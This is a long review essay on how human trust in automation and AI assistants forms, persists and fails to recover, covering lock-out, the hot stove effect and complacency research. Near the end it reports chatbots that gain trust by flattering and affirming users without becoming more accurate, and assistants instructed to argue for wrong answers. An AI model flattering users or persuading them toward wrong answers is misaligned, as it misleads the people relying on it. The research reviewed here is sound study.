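Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested almost exactly this case. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For some people the system made no mistakes, and for the others it wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale.

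Average trust was lowest when the error came last, at 3.01, compared with 3.11 when it came first. The difference was small, and timing was only just significant when Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no error (p = .047). Severity mattered more, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one there. Trust fell most clearly among people in the military role, and conditions did not differ significantly in the social media role.

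Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results about when errors damage trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task did the most damage and another in which severe errors at the beginning did. Their own experiment cannot show whether the effect of a late error lasts, because people rated their trust immediately after it, without the 13 successes that followed an early error and could repair the damage.

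*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that recent outcomes count for more. The researchers reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. The researchers fitted eight models to each student's series of estimates.

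One of these was a Beta model that gave equal weight to every outcome. Among students for whom one model was clearly best, the Beta model was best for between 0% and 9%, depending on the condition. The aid's reliability changed during most of the experiments, so people had good reason to favour recent evidence. But even in the one condition where reliability stayed at 75%, the Beta model was best for only 4% of these students. Guo and Yang's version is more flexible because it can weigh failures and successes differently, but it still gives an old failure as much weight as a new one.

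The most successful model was a version of the "delta rule". Under the simple delta rule, a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure, so older outcomes gradually lose their influence. In this model, a person keeps two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They normally use the slow one but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart, because a large gap suggests that the machine has changed. In most conditions, the slow estimate moved 1% to 4% of the way after each outcome, and the fast one moved 20% to 45%.

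This changes the conclusion about luck. Suppose two people follow the simple delta rule and move 10% of the way after each outcome of an 80% reliable machine. A gap of 0.60 in their initial trust shrinks to about 0.21 after ten uses and practically disappears after 100. But the standard deviation of each person's trust due to luck settles at about 0.09, because the latest few outcomes always matter. The gap between the two people will therefore keep growing and shrinking, and which of them trusts the machine more will keep changing.

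A lasting gap would still need another cause, such as one person responding more strongly to failures than the other. If people move their estimates by different fractions after successes and failures, their average long-run estimate follows the same formula as in the Beta model, with those fractions in place of the weights. Unequal responses to failure therefore produce a lasting gap under either model.

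Strickland and colleagues also found that different kinds of rule best described different people. In 7% to 47% of the clear cases, depending on the condition, the best model involved no learning. Some of these students may not have been trying, but anyone who does not update keeps their initial estimate however much evidence they see. The students estimated reliability rather than rating their trust, so their trust might change according to other rules.

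### A machine that improves

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that people do not always come to trust a machine that gets better, as they should if recent outcomes count for more. In their online experiments, people saw an automated recommendation before saying whether a briefly shown pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. They did this 300 times and rated their trust after every ten trials.

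In the first experiment, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others, changing by ten percentage points every 50 trials. Trust fell in the second group after a delay, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. Even during the last 50 trials, when every recommendation that group received was correct, its trust did not rise.

In both the Beta model and the delta rule, an unbroken run of successes always raises trust, so neither can produce this result if people see every outcome. But participants in this experiment received no feedback about their own answers or the aid's, and could only compare the aid's recommendation with what they thought they had seen. Someone who was right 75% of the time without help would disagree with a perfect aid on one trial in four, and might blame the aid each time.

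That cannot be the whole explanation, because disagreements should still have become less frequent as the aid improved. People may have decided early on that the aid was useless and started ignoring its advice. But their accuracy rose with the aid's reliability, so they were probably using the advice at least some of the time, even as they reported trusting it less and less.

Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. They suggest that confident people may have felt better able to judge the aid. If so, two people who see the same recommendations without feedback could learn different amounts from them.

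In the second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid whose reliability rose from 70% to 100% by the fourth block of 50 trials and stayed there. This time trust rose for the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough, and suggest about 70% as a target.

The comparison between the 50% and 70% groups is weaker than it looks. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately for the later experiment, so they did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The groups also met different sequences throughout, not just at the start. By the end, the aid that began at 50% had made about 75 errors, and the aid that began at 70% had made about 30. The 50% group had 50 trials with a perfect aid, while the 70% group had 150. In the first block, the 70% group also trusted its aid less than the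 50% group did, so a bad first impression does not neatly explain what happened later.

The experiments show that trust can fail to recover when a machine improves and its users receive no feedback. The experiments did not test whether clear feedback would restore trust.

### Does the same person learn in the same way next time?

A difference in how people learn from successes and failures counts as a trait only if each person responds to them in much the same way on different occasions. If so, a model fitted to one person's past trust ratings should predict that person's later ratings better than a model of the average user would.

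In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) studied 51 people who supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. They estimated how each person's trust responded to the robots' performance in one session and used the result to predict that person's trust in a second session. Their estimates allowed good and bad performance to affect trust differently. About a third of the participants seemed to lose trust faster than they gained it, and 8% showed the opposite pattern.

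The largest prediction error for any participant was smaller with individual models than with a single model for everyone, and smaller still with models for two groups of similar people. According to Williams and colleagues, the group models did better than the individual ones because people responded differently in the second session, and the individual models had fitted peculiarities of the first. The comparison is rough, because a small group is less likely to include someone who is very hard to predict. Still, it suggests that how a person learns is only partly stable, even between two sessions on the same occasion.

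People may also differ less in how quickly their trust changes than in how quickly their perceived risk or workload changes. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) models all three during automated driving. Inertia, or how much each state depends on its previous value, varied least between participants for trust and most for perceived risk. This is not strong evidence against lasting differences in how people weigh failures, because in the Beta model, differences in speed alone do not lead to lasting gaps in trust.

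For *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) had 53 participants take part in five sessions over several weeks, with two days between sessions. In each session, participants looked for soldiers in 30 images, receiving an AI recommendation for each before giving a final answer. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten.

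The researchers predicted these ratings with a decision tree, a model that repeatedly splits cases into smaller groups based on the values of its inputs. The inputs included the participant's initial trust, the feedback they had received, how often the AI had disagreed with them, and how often they had agreed with it in the end. Each participant's identification number was also an input, so that the model's predictions could differ between individuals. With 12 inputs, the model explained 69.9% of the variation in trust.

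Information about individual participants did improve the predictions. The model explained 60.7% of the variation without the identification numbers and only 52.0% without initial trust. Removing any other input had a much smaller effect. These figures may understate the importance of lasting differences between people, because initial trust also helps to identify the participant, so when one of these two inputs is removed, the other can partly replace it.

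However, the researchers left out the first session because trust varied so much during it. This removed the period when experience was probably changing trust the most, which makes stable differences look more important. The identification numbers could help only because the model had been trained on other ratings from the same people, so it might do much worse with someone new. The numbers also capture anything that is constant about a person, including a habit of giving high ratings.

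These participants' initial trust still mattered a lot after several sessions, although starting points fade quickly in the Beta model. They had little reason to change their trust because they saw so little of the AI's record. They did not see the result of each recommendation as they went along, and feedback came the next day. One group then received overall scores for themselves and the AI, another saw explanations and correct answers for six of the 30 images, and a third learned only how their own score compared with the best and worst.

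## How the decision to use a system limits what its user learns

Fer and colleagues withheld most of the AI's record from their participants, but people also see less of a machine's performance when they choose not to use it. An operator who has switched off the pump controller may keep distrusting it long after engineers have fixed it.

In the calculations with the Beta model and the delta rule, users saw every outcome, so differences in their starting points faded. If people see outcomes only when they trust a machine enough to use it, an early difference may last.

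### Gao and Lee's model

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this loop mathematically. It extends decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference between two options drifts and fluctuates until it crosses a threshold and the person chooses. The model links a series of these choices, so that each choice affects what the person can observe before the next one.

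The model starts with the person's belief about the automation's capability, which covers both its faults and its ordinary performance. When the person can observe the automation, the belief moves towards the truth:

belief now = previous belief + (true capability − previous belief) / b₁

The belief closes half of the gap at each step if b₁ is 2, and a tenth if b₁ is 10. A low b₁ represents an interface that clearly shows what the automation is doing. This way of updating the belief is the delta rule again, applied to capability instead of to single successes and failures.

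When the person cannot observe the automation, a different equation applies:

belief now = previous belief + (initial belief − previous belief) / b₀

The belief now drifts back towards what it was before the person first used the automation. The number b₀ sets the speed of this drift.

Trust follows belief with a delay:

trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × belief now + noise

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means trust changes slowly. The noise is a random amount, different at each step, that represents everything else that affects trust, such as shifts in attention. Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the person's belief about their own manual skill replacing their belief about the automation.

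The last step compares the two:

preference = trust − self-confidence

People switch from working by hand to using the automation when their preference for the automation rises above a threshold, θ, and switch back when it falls below −θ. Between these two values, they continue as they are.

### Automation that people can observe only by using it

Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe whether or not they rely on it, such as an air traffic controller's radar, from automation that they can observe only when they use it, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter. Similarly, people who always leave the automation on do not find out how well they would do by hand.

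Suppose, in an example based on Gao and Lee's equations, that engineers have just repaired a fault in automation whose performance users can observe only while using it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automation is now worth 0.8. Users know that manual skill is worth 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1 on either side of that value, a user turns the automation off when trust falls below 0.5 and on again when trust rises above 0.7.

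When the automation is repaired, all the users believe it is worth only 0.4, because they have just watched it fail. One user still has it on because their trust is 0.51, and another has it off because theirs is 0.49. Without noise, and with belief and trust each closing half of the gap at every step, the two users' trust develops as follows.

| Steps after the repair | Kept it on | Turned it off, initial belief 0.5 | Turned it off, initial belief 0.75 |
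|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.71 (turns it back on) |
| Long run | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The user who kept the automation on sees it working well and comes to trust it fully. The user with an initial belief of 0.5 does not see it working, so their trust drifts back to 0.5 and never reaches the 0.7 needed to try it again. This user is in lock-out, because seeing the automation work would change their mind but they will not turn it on. A difference of 0.02 in trust when the users decided whether to keep the automation on has become a lasting difference of 0.30.

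The user with an initial belief of 0.75 also turned the automation off, but starts using it again after five steps. This user has learned nothing new about the automation, but the memory of the fault has faded and a favourable preconception has replaced it. Users will return in this way if and only if their initial belief is above 0.7.

A trait such as trust propensity can therefore decide whether lock-out occurs. But it has no lasting effect on users who never turn the automation off, because what they see replaces what they first believed. A study that correlates propensity with use across both these users and those who quit might find only a weak link, even if propensity was decisive for those who quit.

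Initial beliefs can come from experience with other tasks as well as from disposition. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. People with a higher propensity to trust automation expected the AI to be more accurate before seeing it perform. Expectations also carried over between tasks. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. So a person might start at 0.75 instead of 0.5 because of a trusting disposition or because the same system had done well at something else.

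Biswas and colleagues also found that people decided whether to hand over work based mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, and less on their confidence in themselves. Gao and Lee's simple subtraction may therefore give self-confidence too much weight for systems of this kind.

Noise makes lock-out temporary. In the illustration, the locked-out user's preference settles at an average of −0.1 and has to exceed 0.1 before the user tries the automation again. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters both trust and self-confidence at every step, preference will exceed 0.1 on about 11% of steps, and the user will probably try the automation again within 20 steps. Gao and Lee's formula for the threshold implies this amount of noise for their operators with the clearest display. With half as much noise, preference exceeds 0.1 on less than 1% of steps, and the average wait is more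 than a hundred steps.

Noise can also lead the user who kept using the system to stop. That user's preference averages 0.2 in the long run, and with the larger amount of noise it would fall below −0.1 on about 3% of steps. Given enough time, every user would spend some of it in each mode, and the chance event that first separated them would stop mattering. How long this takes depends on how much people's trust fluctuates and how often they reconsider. Someone who reconsiders every minute may escape lock-out in an afternoon, while a company that reviews its software once a year may stay locked out for decades.

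Gao and Lee simulated operators who could use automation or work by hand. The automation was better than manual control except during a fault. They compared automation that operators could observe while working by hand with automation that they could not, keeping everything else equal. Use was the same for both kinds until the fault ended. After that, the simulated operators went back sooner to the automation they could observe.

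They suggest that this difference may explain why earlier experiments conflict. Trust did not fully recover when an automatic pump controller improved, but in other studies people immediately resumed using automation once it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks, so the kind of automation may not have been the reason.

### Testing the model on 24 operators

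Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Faults of increasing size affected the automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Half the groups heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while the others heard meaningless noise. Every trial began with the automation on, and people could switch it off at any time. They tended to use automatic control for either all of a trial or none of it.

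The four groups differed in what they heard and in which faults came first. For each group, Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and compared how the simulated and real operators were spread between automatic and manual control in each trial. The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in these distributions.

All 100 simulated operators in a group had the same parameters, including initial beliefs, and differed only in the random noise that affected their trust and self-confidence. But when a fault occurred, some switched to manual control while others left the automation on, much as the real operators did. People with the same dispositions could therefore differ widely in how much they rely on the same machine.

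But this does not prove that the real operators had identical dispositions. Gao and Lee changed one parameter at a time for one group, and the results help explain why.

| Simulation of the group with informative sound and manual faults first | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Published settings | 79% |
| No noise | 48% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold raised from 0.27 to 0.7 | 4% |
| No delay between belief and trust (s = 1) | 77% |
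| Very low initial belief in the automation | 75% |
| Very low initial belief in one's own manual skill | 29% |

The simulated operators behave differently only because of noise. Gao and Lee define noise as the effect of everything other than perceived capability, which would include a stable tendency to trust machines. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, and these models differed in how strongly the person responded to good and bad performance.

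A distribution also does not show which operators behaved in which way. Suppose two of six operators work by hand during one fault, and two of six do so during the next. The same two people both times would suggest a lasting difference between operators, while a different two would be better explained by chance. The distributions are the same either way, so a model can fit them well without correctly predicting which operators work by hand.

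The 79% fit is also weaker evidence than it appears. The 24 people were split into four groups, so each real distribution came from about six people, and Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted well. Removing the delay in trust lowered the fit by only two percentage points. These data therefore strongly support a threshold but barely support the claim that trust changes slowly.

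The comparison also did not test lock-out from automation. Every trial began with the automation on, so Gao and Lee treated it as observable to everyone, and a very low initial belief in the automation therefore barely changed the fit. The simulated operators could observe their manual skill only when they used it. When Gao and Lee gave them a very low initial belief in that skill, too many left the automation on, and the fit fell to 29%. In the model, the same mechanism thus produces lock-in to automation, because people rely on a machine when they have never found out how well they could do without it.

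The data on self-confidence offer slight evidence of real differences between people. The model's predictions correlated with average self-confidence at .82 to .86 in most groups, but at only .47 in one. Gao and Lee traced much of the discrepancy to a single participant, whose self-confidence fell sharply when a fault began while other people's did not. One participant is too few to support a general conclusion, but averaging over people or treating their differences as noise would hide such cases.

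### The hot stove effect

Lock-out is an example of a more general problem in learning from experience, called the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the Relative Importance of the Hot Stove Effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's observation that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will not jump on a cold one either.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, developed this observation into a theory. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so when they overestimate an option, they keep choosing it and discover their mistake. The mistake remains when they underestimate an option, because they stop choosing it. This sensible policy leaves them biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

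Denrell and March offer their theory as an alternative to explanations based on traits. A person who avoids risk or resists change may have started out as willing as anyone else and had one bad early experience, though observers usually attribute the behavior to a risk-averse or conservative character. The same could be true of an operator who seems to have a distrustful personality.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a bad first impression only makes people try an option less, rather than give it up. In his example, an option's payoffs vary randomly around an average of zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative, and finally takes the plain average of all the payoffs observed.

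An early average of 1 shrinks, on average, to about 0.17 after ten further observations, while an early average of −1 is followed by only one and shrinks to about −0.67. Good and bad first impressions are equally common, but the bad ones shrink less. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the learners' final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

When people use a system less after seeing it fail, users of identical machines can end up with very different experiences of its reliability. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and everyone tries it twice. The 64% of users who see no errors use it ten more times, and the rest use it once more. On average, the first group will have seen it succeed 83% of the time and the second group 56% of the time, a gap of 27 percentage points. If everyone had used it 12 times regardless of their first impression,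 the gap between the same two groups would have been only 9 points, so the users' reaction to early luck roughly tripled it.

These users have not misused their evidence, since each has simply counted successes. Denrell shows that rational learners, who give less weight to a small sample by correctly combining their evidence with accurate expectations about the range of options, have beliefs that are right on average. But if those expectations and the payoffs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with beliefs below that average.

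Learners with a favourable first impression gather plenty of evidence, and some of them find that they were too optimistic, so their beliefs fall below the average. Those with an unfavourable first impression gather little evidence, so fewer of them revise their beliefs to above the average. As a result, most learners end up with slightly low beliefs, which are balanced in the average by a minority with very high ones.

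Whether such differences last depends on whether people keep using the system. In Denrell's model the bias disappears as the number of observations grows, so trust converges as long as use never stops completely, though it may do so very slowly. A person who uses a system once a week needs almost two years to make the 100 observations that a daily user makes in a little over three months, and the system will probably have changed by then.

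Denrell and March also found that people are more willing to try risky and new options when they learn slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory. This matches the illustration based on Gao and Lee's equations, where one user returned because the memory of the fault had faded and others would return because of noise. But forgetting also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are bad. An operator who forgets faults quickly will go back to a controller whether or not anyone has repaired it.

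*Why So Cynical?* reports experimental evidence that feedback affects trust between people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. Overall, they greatly underestimated how many of the strangers were trustworthy. One group learned how every stranger would have behaved, a second learned this only about the strangers they trusted, and a third never learned it.

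Participants who always received feedback became less cynical than both other groups. Since people who received no feedback were also too cynical, one-sided feedback cannot have caused the cynicism in the first place. But seeing what happened after their refusals helped people correct it. The participants judged a series of different people, so the experiment does not show how trust in a single partner or machine would develop.

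### When using a system reveals little

Gao and Lee assume that people who use automation can see how well it performs. That is reasonable for a pump, where the operator can watch the flow, but less so for a system that gives advice on questions the user cannot answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the basic design, participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one.

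When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time. After several conversations, people whose assistant was always wrong were no more resistant to it than people whose assistant was always right.

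Jones and colleagues chose questions that people usually found hard; average accuracy in an earlier test was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. A user who knew more about the subject might notice bad advice without help, and five conversations give a user little experience. But people often ask for advice because they do not know the answer, and many never find out whether the advice was right.

In Gao and Lee's equations, users who cannot judge the automation even while using it drift back to their initial beliefs, just as they would if they had turned it off. If two such users start with different beliefs, the difference will persist however much they use the system, and no early accident is needed to explain it. So the less users can learn about a system's performance by using it, the more a lasting difference in trust may be due to their initial beliefs.

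This also limits the hot stove effect. People correct overestimates faster than underestimates only if using the system reveals its errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance on the assistants tended to start high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Without such evidence, too much trust can last as long as too little. Even people who could detect errors may miss them if they stop checking.

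### Are there two stable states?

In 2022, some researchers proposed treating reliance on automation as a system with phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change caused by a gradual one, as when water cools steadily and freezes at a particular temperature. In their account, the properties of the automation, the person and the environment are parameters, and a small change in one of them can make a person stop using the automation. The researchers noted that models of trust were acquiring more parameters, and argued for simpler models that could analyse behaviour as it happens.

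Systems that change abruptly often show hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on their history as well as on present conditions. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, the heating at 20 degrees may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

Gao and Lee's model has the same property. In the illustration, users turn the automation off when their trust falls below 0.5 and on when it rises above 0.7. Without noise, two users who both have trust of 0.6 may therefore differ in their reliance indefinitely, one leaving the automation on and the other leaving it off, even if both can observe it all the time.

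Trust itself can have two stable levels only if a person must use the automation to see how it performs. Without noise, the automation's capability must also be high enough that someone who is using it will continue, and the person's initial belief must be low enough that someone who is not using it will not start. With the earlier numbers, capability must be above 0.5 and initial belief below 0.7. When both conditions hold, a person could end up either with trust that matches the automation's capability or not using it, depending on what happened early on.

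No experiment yet seems to have shown two such stable states of trust in a machine. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose modelling trust as a hysteresis cycle, by analogy with materials whose response lags behind its cause. A lag alone would not imply two stable states, because if trust merely changes slowly, two people with different histories will still reach the same level of trust eventually.

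The experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues comes closer, because trust at a given level of reliability depended on whether the aid was getting better or worse. But each level lasted only 50 trials, too few to show where trust would have settled. A convincing test would give people different early experiences so that their trust diverged, then keep the machine constant for long enough to see whether their trust converged again.

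In a driving experiment, Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, found that drivers' trust in an automated vehicle fell after malfunctions and requests to take over, then recovered as the vehicle drove without errors. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand prevented the drop. The recovery suggests that a bad experience does not generally damage trust permanently. But these drivers regained trust while watching the vehicle drive well, and someone who had stopped using the system would not have had that opportunity.

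Data on when drivers switch automation on and off offer some support for all-or-nothing reliance, though not for everyone. *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2021) compared the two best and two worst performers in a simulated driving task with an optional automated assistant. The worst performers went for long periods either using the assistant or driving themselves, while the best used the assistant briefly but regularly throughout.

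Frequent switching would give a driver up-to-date information about both options, which might be why those drivers did well. They might just as well have understood the assistant early and switched often because they knew when it would help. Data from four people chosen for their extreme scores can't show which explanation is right, and a driver who spent long periods in one mode was not necessarily stuck there.

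*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* provides data on individual thresholds from 16 drivers. They all had identical automation that never made an error, although nobody told them so. The model assumes that a driver uses the automation when trust or mental workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or when perceived risk is below its threshold. Two drivers never switched modes during the part of the drive that the researchers analysed. For most of the others, switching depended on trust, perceived risk or both.

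If these thresholds are lasting traits, a model fitted to the first half of a drive should predict the second half. The researchers tested this on the seven drivers whom the model described best. Its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct more than 80% of the time for four drivers, but only 36% to 67% of the time for the other three. So even within a single drive, the fitted thresholds predicted behavior reliably for only some drivers.

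This model cannot detect lock-out, because it assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off. It also uses the same threshold for switching on and switching off, which rules out hysteresis. The researchers plan to test a version in which trust changes differently when the driver is not using the automation.

### Assistants that adapt to their users

In all these cases, everyone had the same machine, even if they used it differently. The chatbots with memory described in *The User-In-Context Framework*, by contrast, differ from user to user because they adapt to the preferences people state, the topics they pursue and the answers they accept. Users also adapt, by learning which requests work and how to avoid the chatbot's weaknesses.

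Gao and Lee's model could represent this only if the automation's true capability depended on the person's past use. Suppose an assistant's capability is 0.5 for a new user and 0.8 for someone who has used it for several months. One person gives up after a week and trusts it at 0.5, while another continues and comes to trust it at 0.8. Both people's trust matches the capability of the assistant they have. If the first person made a mistake, it was about how capable the assistant could have become, which even a perfect view of its current performance would not show.

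Adaptation can also raise trust without making an assistant more useful. According to the framework, a chatbot that mostly affirms its user can increase the user's confidence while accuracy stays the same. This argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but Jones and colleagues provide related evidence from experiments in which flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Two equally accurate assistants might therefore gain different amounts of trust because one has learned to agree with its user more often.

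Companies add further differences when they update a chatbot or offer different versions to free and paying customers, sometimes without telling users about a change. Researchers who want to compare how people respond to the same assistant would have to turn off its memory and keep everyone on one version. To study it in ordinary use, they need a record of what each person's copy did.

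## Complacency as a disposition and as a product of reliable machines

People can also stop learning about a system while they are still using it. An operator who leaves the pump controller running but never looks at its readings will miss its faults and will probably overrate it. Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its failure rate warrants. Complacent operators can get stuck with too much trust in a controller, just as operators who switch it off can get stuck with too little.

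In 1993 the psychologists Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published two studies of complacency. One introduced a questionnaire to identify people prone to it, and the other was an experiment that made people complacent by changing how the machine behaved. If complacency is a disposition, two operators should differ from the first day in how closely they watch the machine, and should differ in the same way with the next one. If reliable machines produce it, the operators may start out equally watchful, and then either one becomes less watchful than the other or both become neglectful.

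### How much checking is enough

Checking a machine only rarely can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and a missed fault takes ten minutes to repair. Checking every output then saves time only if the machine fails more than once in 60 outputs. An operator who doesn't check a machine that fails once in 1,000 outputs saves time overall, even if a fault occasionally gets through.

For this reason, some researchers object to calling people complacent merely because they missed an error, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. These researchers would instead compare how often a person checks with how often it would be best to check. Even so, studies have often measured complacency by missed or slowly detected errors.

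The ten-second calculation also assumes that the operator knows the failure rate. Operators learn that rate largely by checking, so someone who checks too little may never find out that they should check more.

### Questionnaires for complacency

People taking Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's Complacency-Potential Rating Scale say how far they agree with statements about familiar kinds of automation. Two examples are that people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller, and that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer. The research organisation MITRE (2021) describes a scale of 20 statements, which the developers gave to 139 undergraduates and then to another 175, with similar results. Merritt and colleagues, however, count 16 statements, only 12 of which appear in the original article.

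The developers thought that favourable attitudes to automation could lead to "premature cognitive commitment", which means settling on a first impression and not re-examining it. But the statements about cash machines and landing systems do not mention checking the machines. A person could agree that automatic landing has made flying safer and still think that pilots should watch it closely.

In the original data, the statements fell into four groups, which the developers called confidence, reliance, trust and safety. People answered the statements within each group very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, ranged from .82 to .95. Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 available statements to 475 online workers and found much lower values: .71 for confidence, .39 for reliance, .38 for trust and .34 for safety. Neither the four groups nor a single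 overall score fit the new answers well. The missing statements may explain part of the drop, because shorter sets of questions tend to have lower alphas. Some of the technologies in the scale had also gone out of use.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements, many of them about being busy, because people mostly neglect automation when other work competes for their attention. The answers formed two scales. "Alleviating Workload" measures how willing people are to hand tasks to a machine. "Monitoring" measures how strongly they believe that they don't need to watch the machine afterwards, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." The two scores correlated at only .14, so people who like to delegate to machines are only slightly more likely to think they don't need to watch them.

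Merritt and colleagues tested whether any of the scales predicted complacency by asking the same people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do.

| Scale | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with propensity to trust machines | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 scale (12 statements) | .74 | .54 | −.08 |
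| Alleviating Workload | .84 | .56 | −.07 |
| Monitoring | .77 | .16 | −.38 |

Merritt and colleagues label the outcome "complacency". The wording of the questions and answers leaves little doubt that, in the last correlation, people who thought monitoring was a waste of time said they would do less of it, although at one point they interpret the correlation the other way round.

The 1993 scale overlaps heavily with trust propensity and hardly predicts even what people say they would do. The Monitoring scale predicts these self-reports much better and is only weakly related to trust propensity. So if some people do have a standing disposition to monitor machines too little, it is probably distinct from a disposition to trust them, and two operators who trust machines equally in general could still differ in how closely they watch one.

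The correlation of −.38 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time will probably say that they would rarely monitor, whatever they do in a real car. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against actual behaviour, for example by tracking people's eyes. They also note that researchers had not yet tested whether complacency potential carries over from one technology to another. For example, a person might watch a self-driving car anxiously but never check a spreadsheet.

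Respondents largely agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance, with an average answer of about 4 on a five-point scale. They were much more divided over whether it is usually necessary to pay much attention to automation while it runs, and their average answer was almost exactly neutral.

### Complacency scores and actual checking

In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, Drzakowski (2005) compared complacency scores with behaviour. The 253 participants, all students, had 20 minutes to screen X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and earned points for speed and accuracy. An automated weapons detector could advise them. For some students it was right 85% of the time and never broke down, and for others it was right 65% of the time and sometimes broke down.

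The students used the detector so little at first that Drzakowski added a second version of the task, in which the detector gave advice on every image. About half the students did this version. They could still overrule the detector, so Drzakowski measured monitoring by how often they disagreed with it and how many of its wrong recommendations they rejected.

Scores on the 1993 complacency scale correlated at .23 with students' trust in the detector before the task and at about zero with their trust afterwards. The scores did not predict monitoring, correlating at .00 with students' disagreements with the detector overall and at −.06 with disagreements when the detector was wrong. Conscientiousness and extraversion did not significantly predict monitoring either.

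The study could have missed a modest link. Cronbach's alpha for the complacency scale was only .65, and random inconsistency in the answers weakens any correlation. The reported significance level also implies that the correlation of −.06 came only from the 124 or so students who had to use the detector. With that number, a true correlation of −.2 is still possible. Disagreement with the detector is also a rough measure of checking, because a student who examined every image closely but was bad at spotting knives would have missed many of the detector's errors.

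Trust in the detector was related to monitoring only when Drzakowski measured trust after the task. Students who rejected fewer of the wrong recommendations finished with more trust (standardised regression coefficient −.36). Trust before the task had a coefficient of −.15, which was not statistically significant. Growing trust may have led some students to check less, or students who overlooked errors may have come to trust the detector because they had overlooked them. Both could be true, in which case each effect would strengthen the other.

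### Making people complacent

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* that the machine's behaviour can cause people to miss its failures. In four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight, forty people had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and people had to catch those themselves.

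The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. In some conditions reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and in others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, people with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with alternating reliability.

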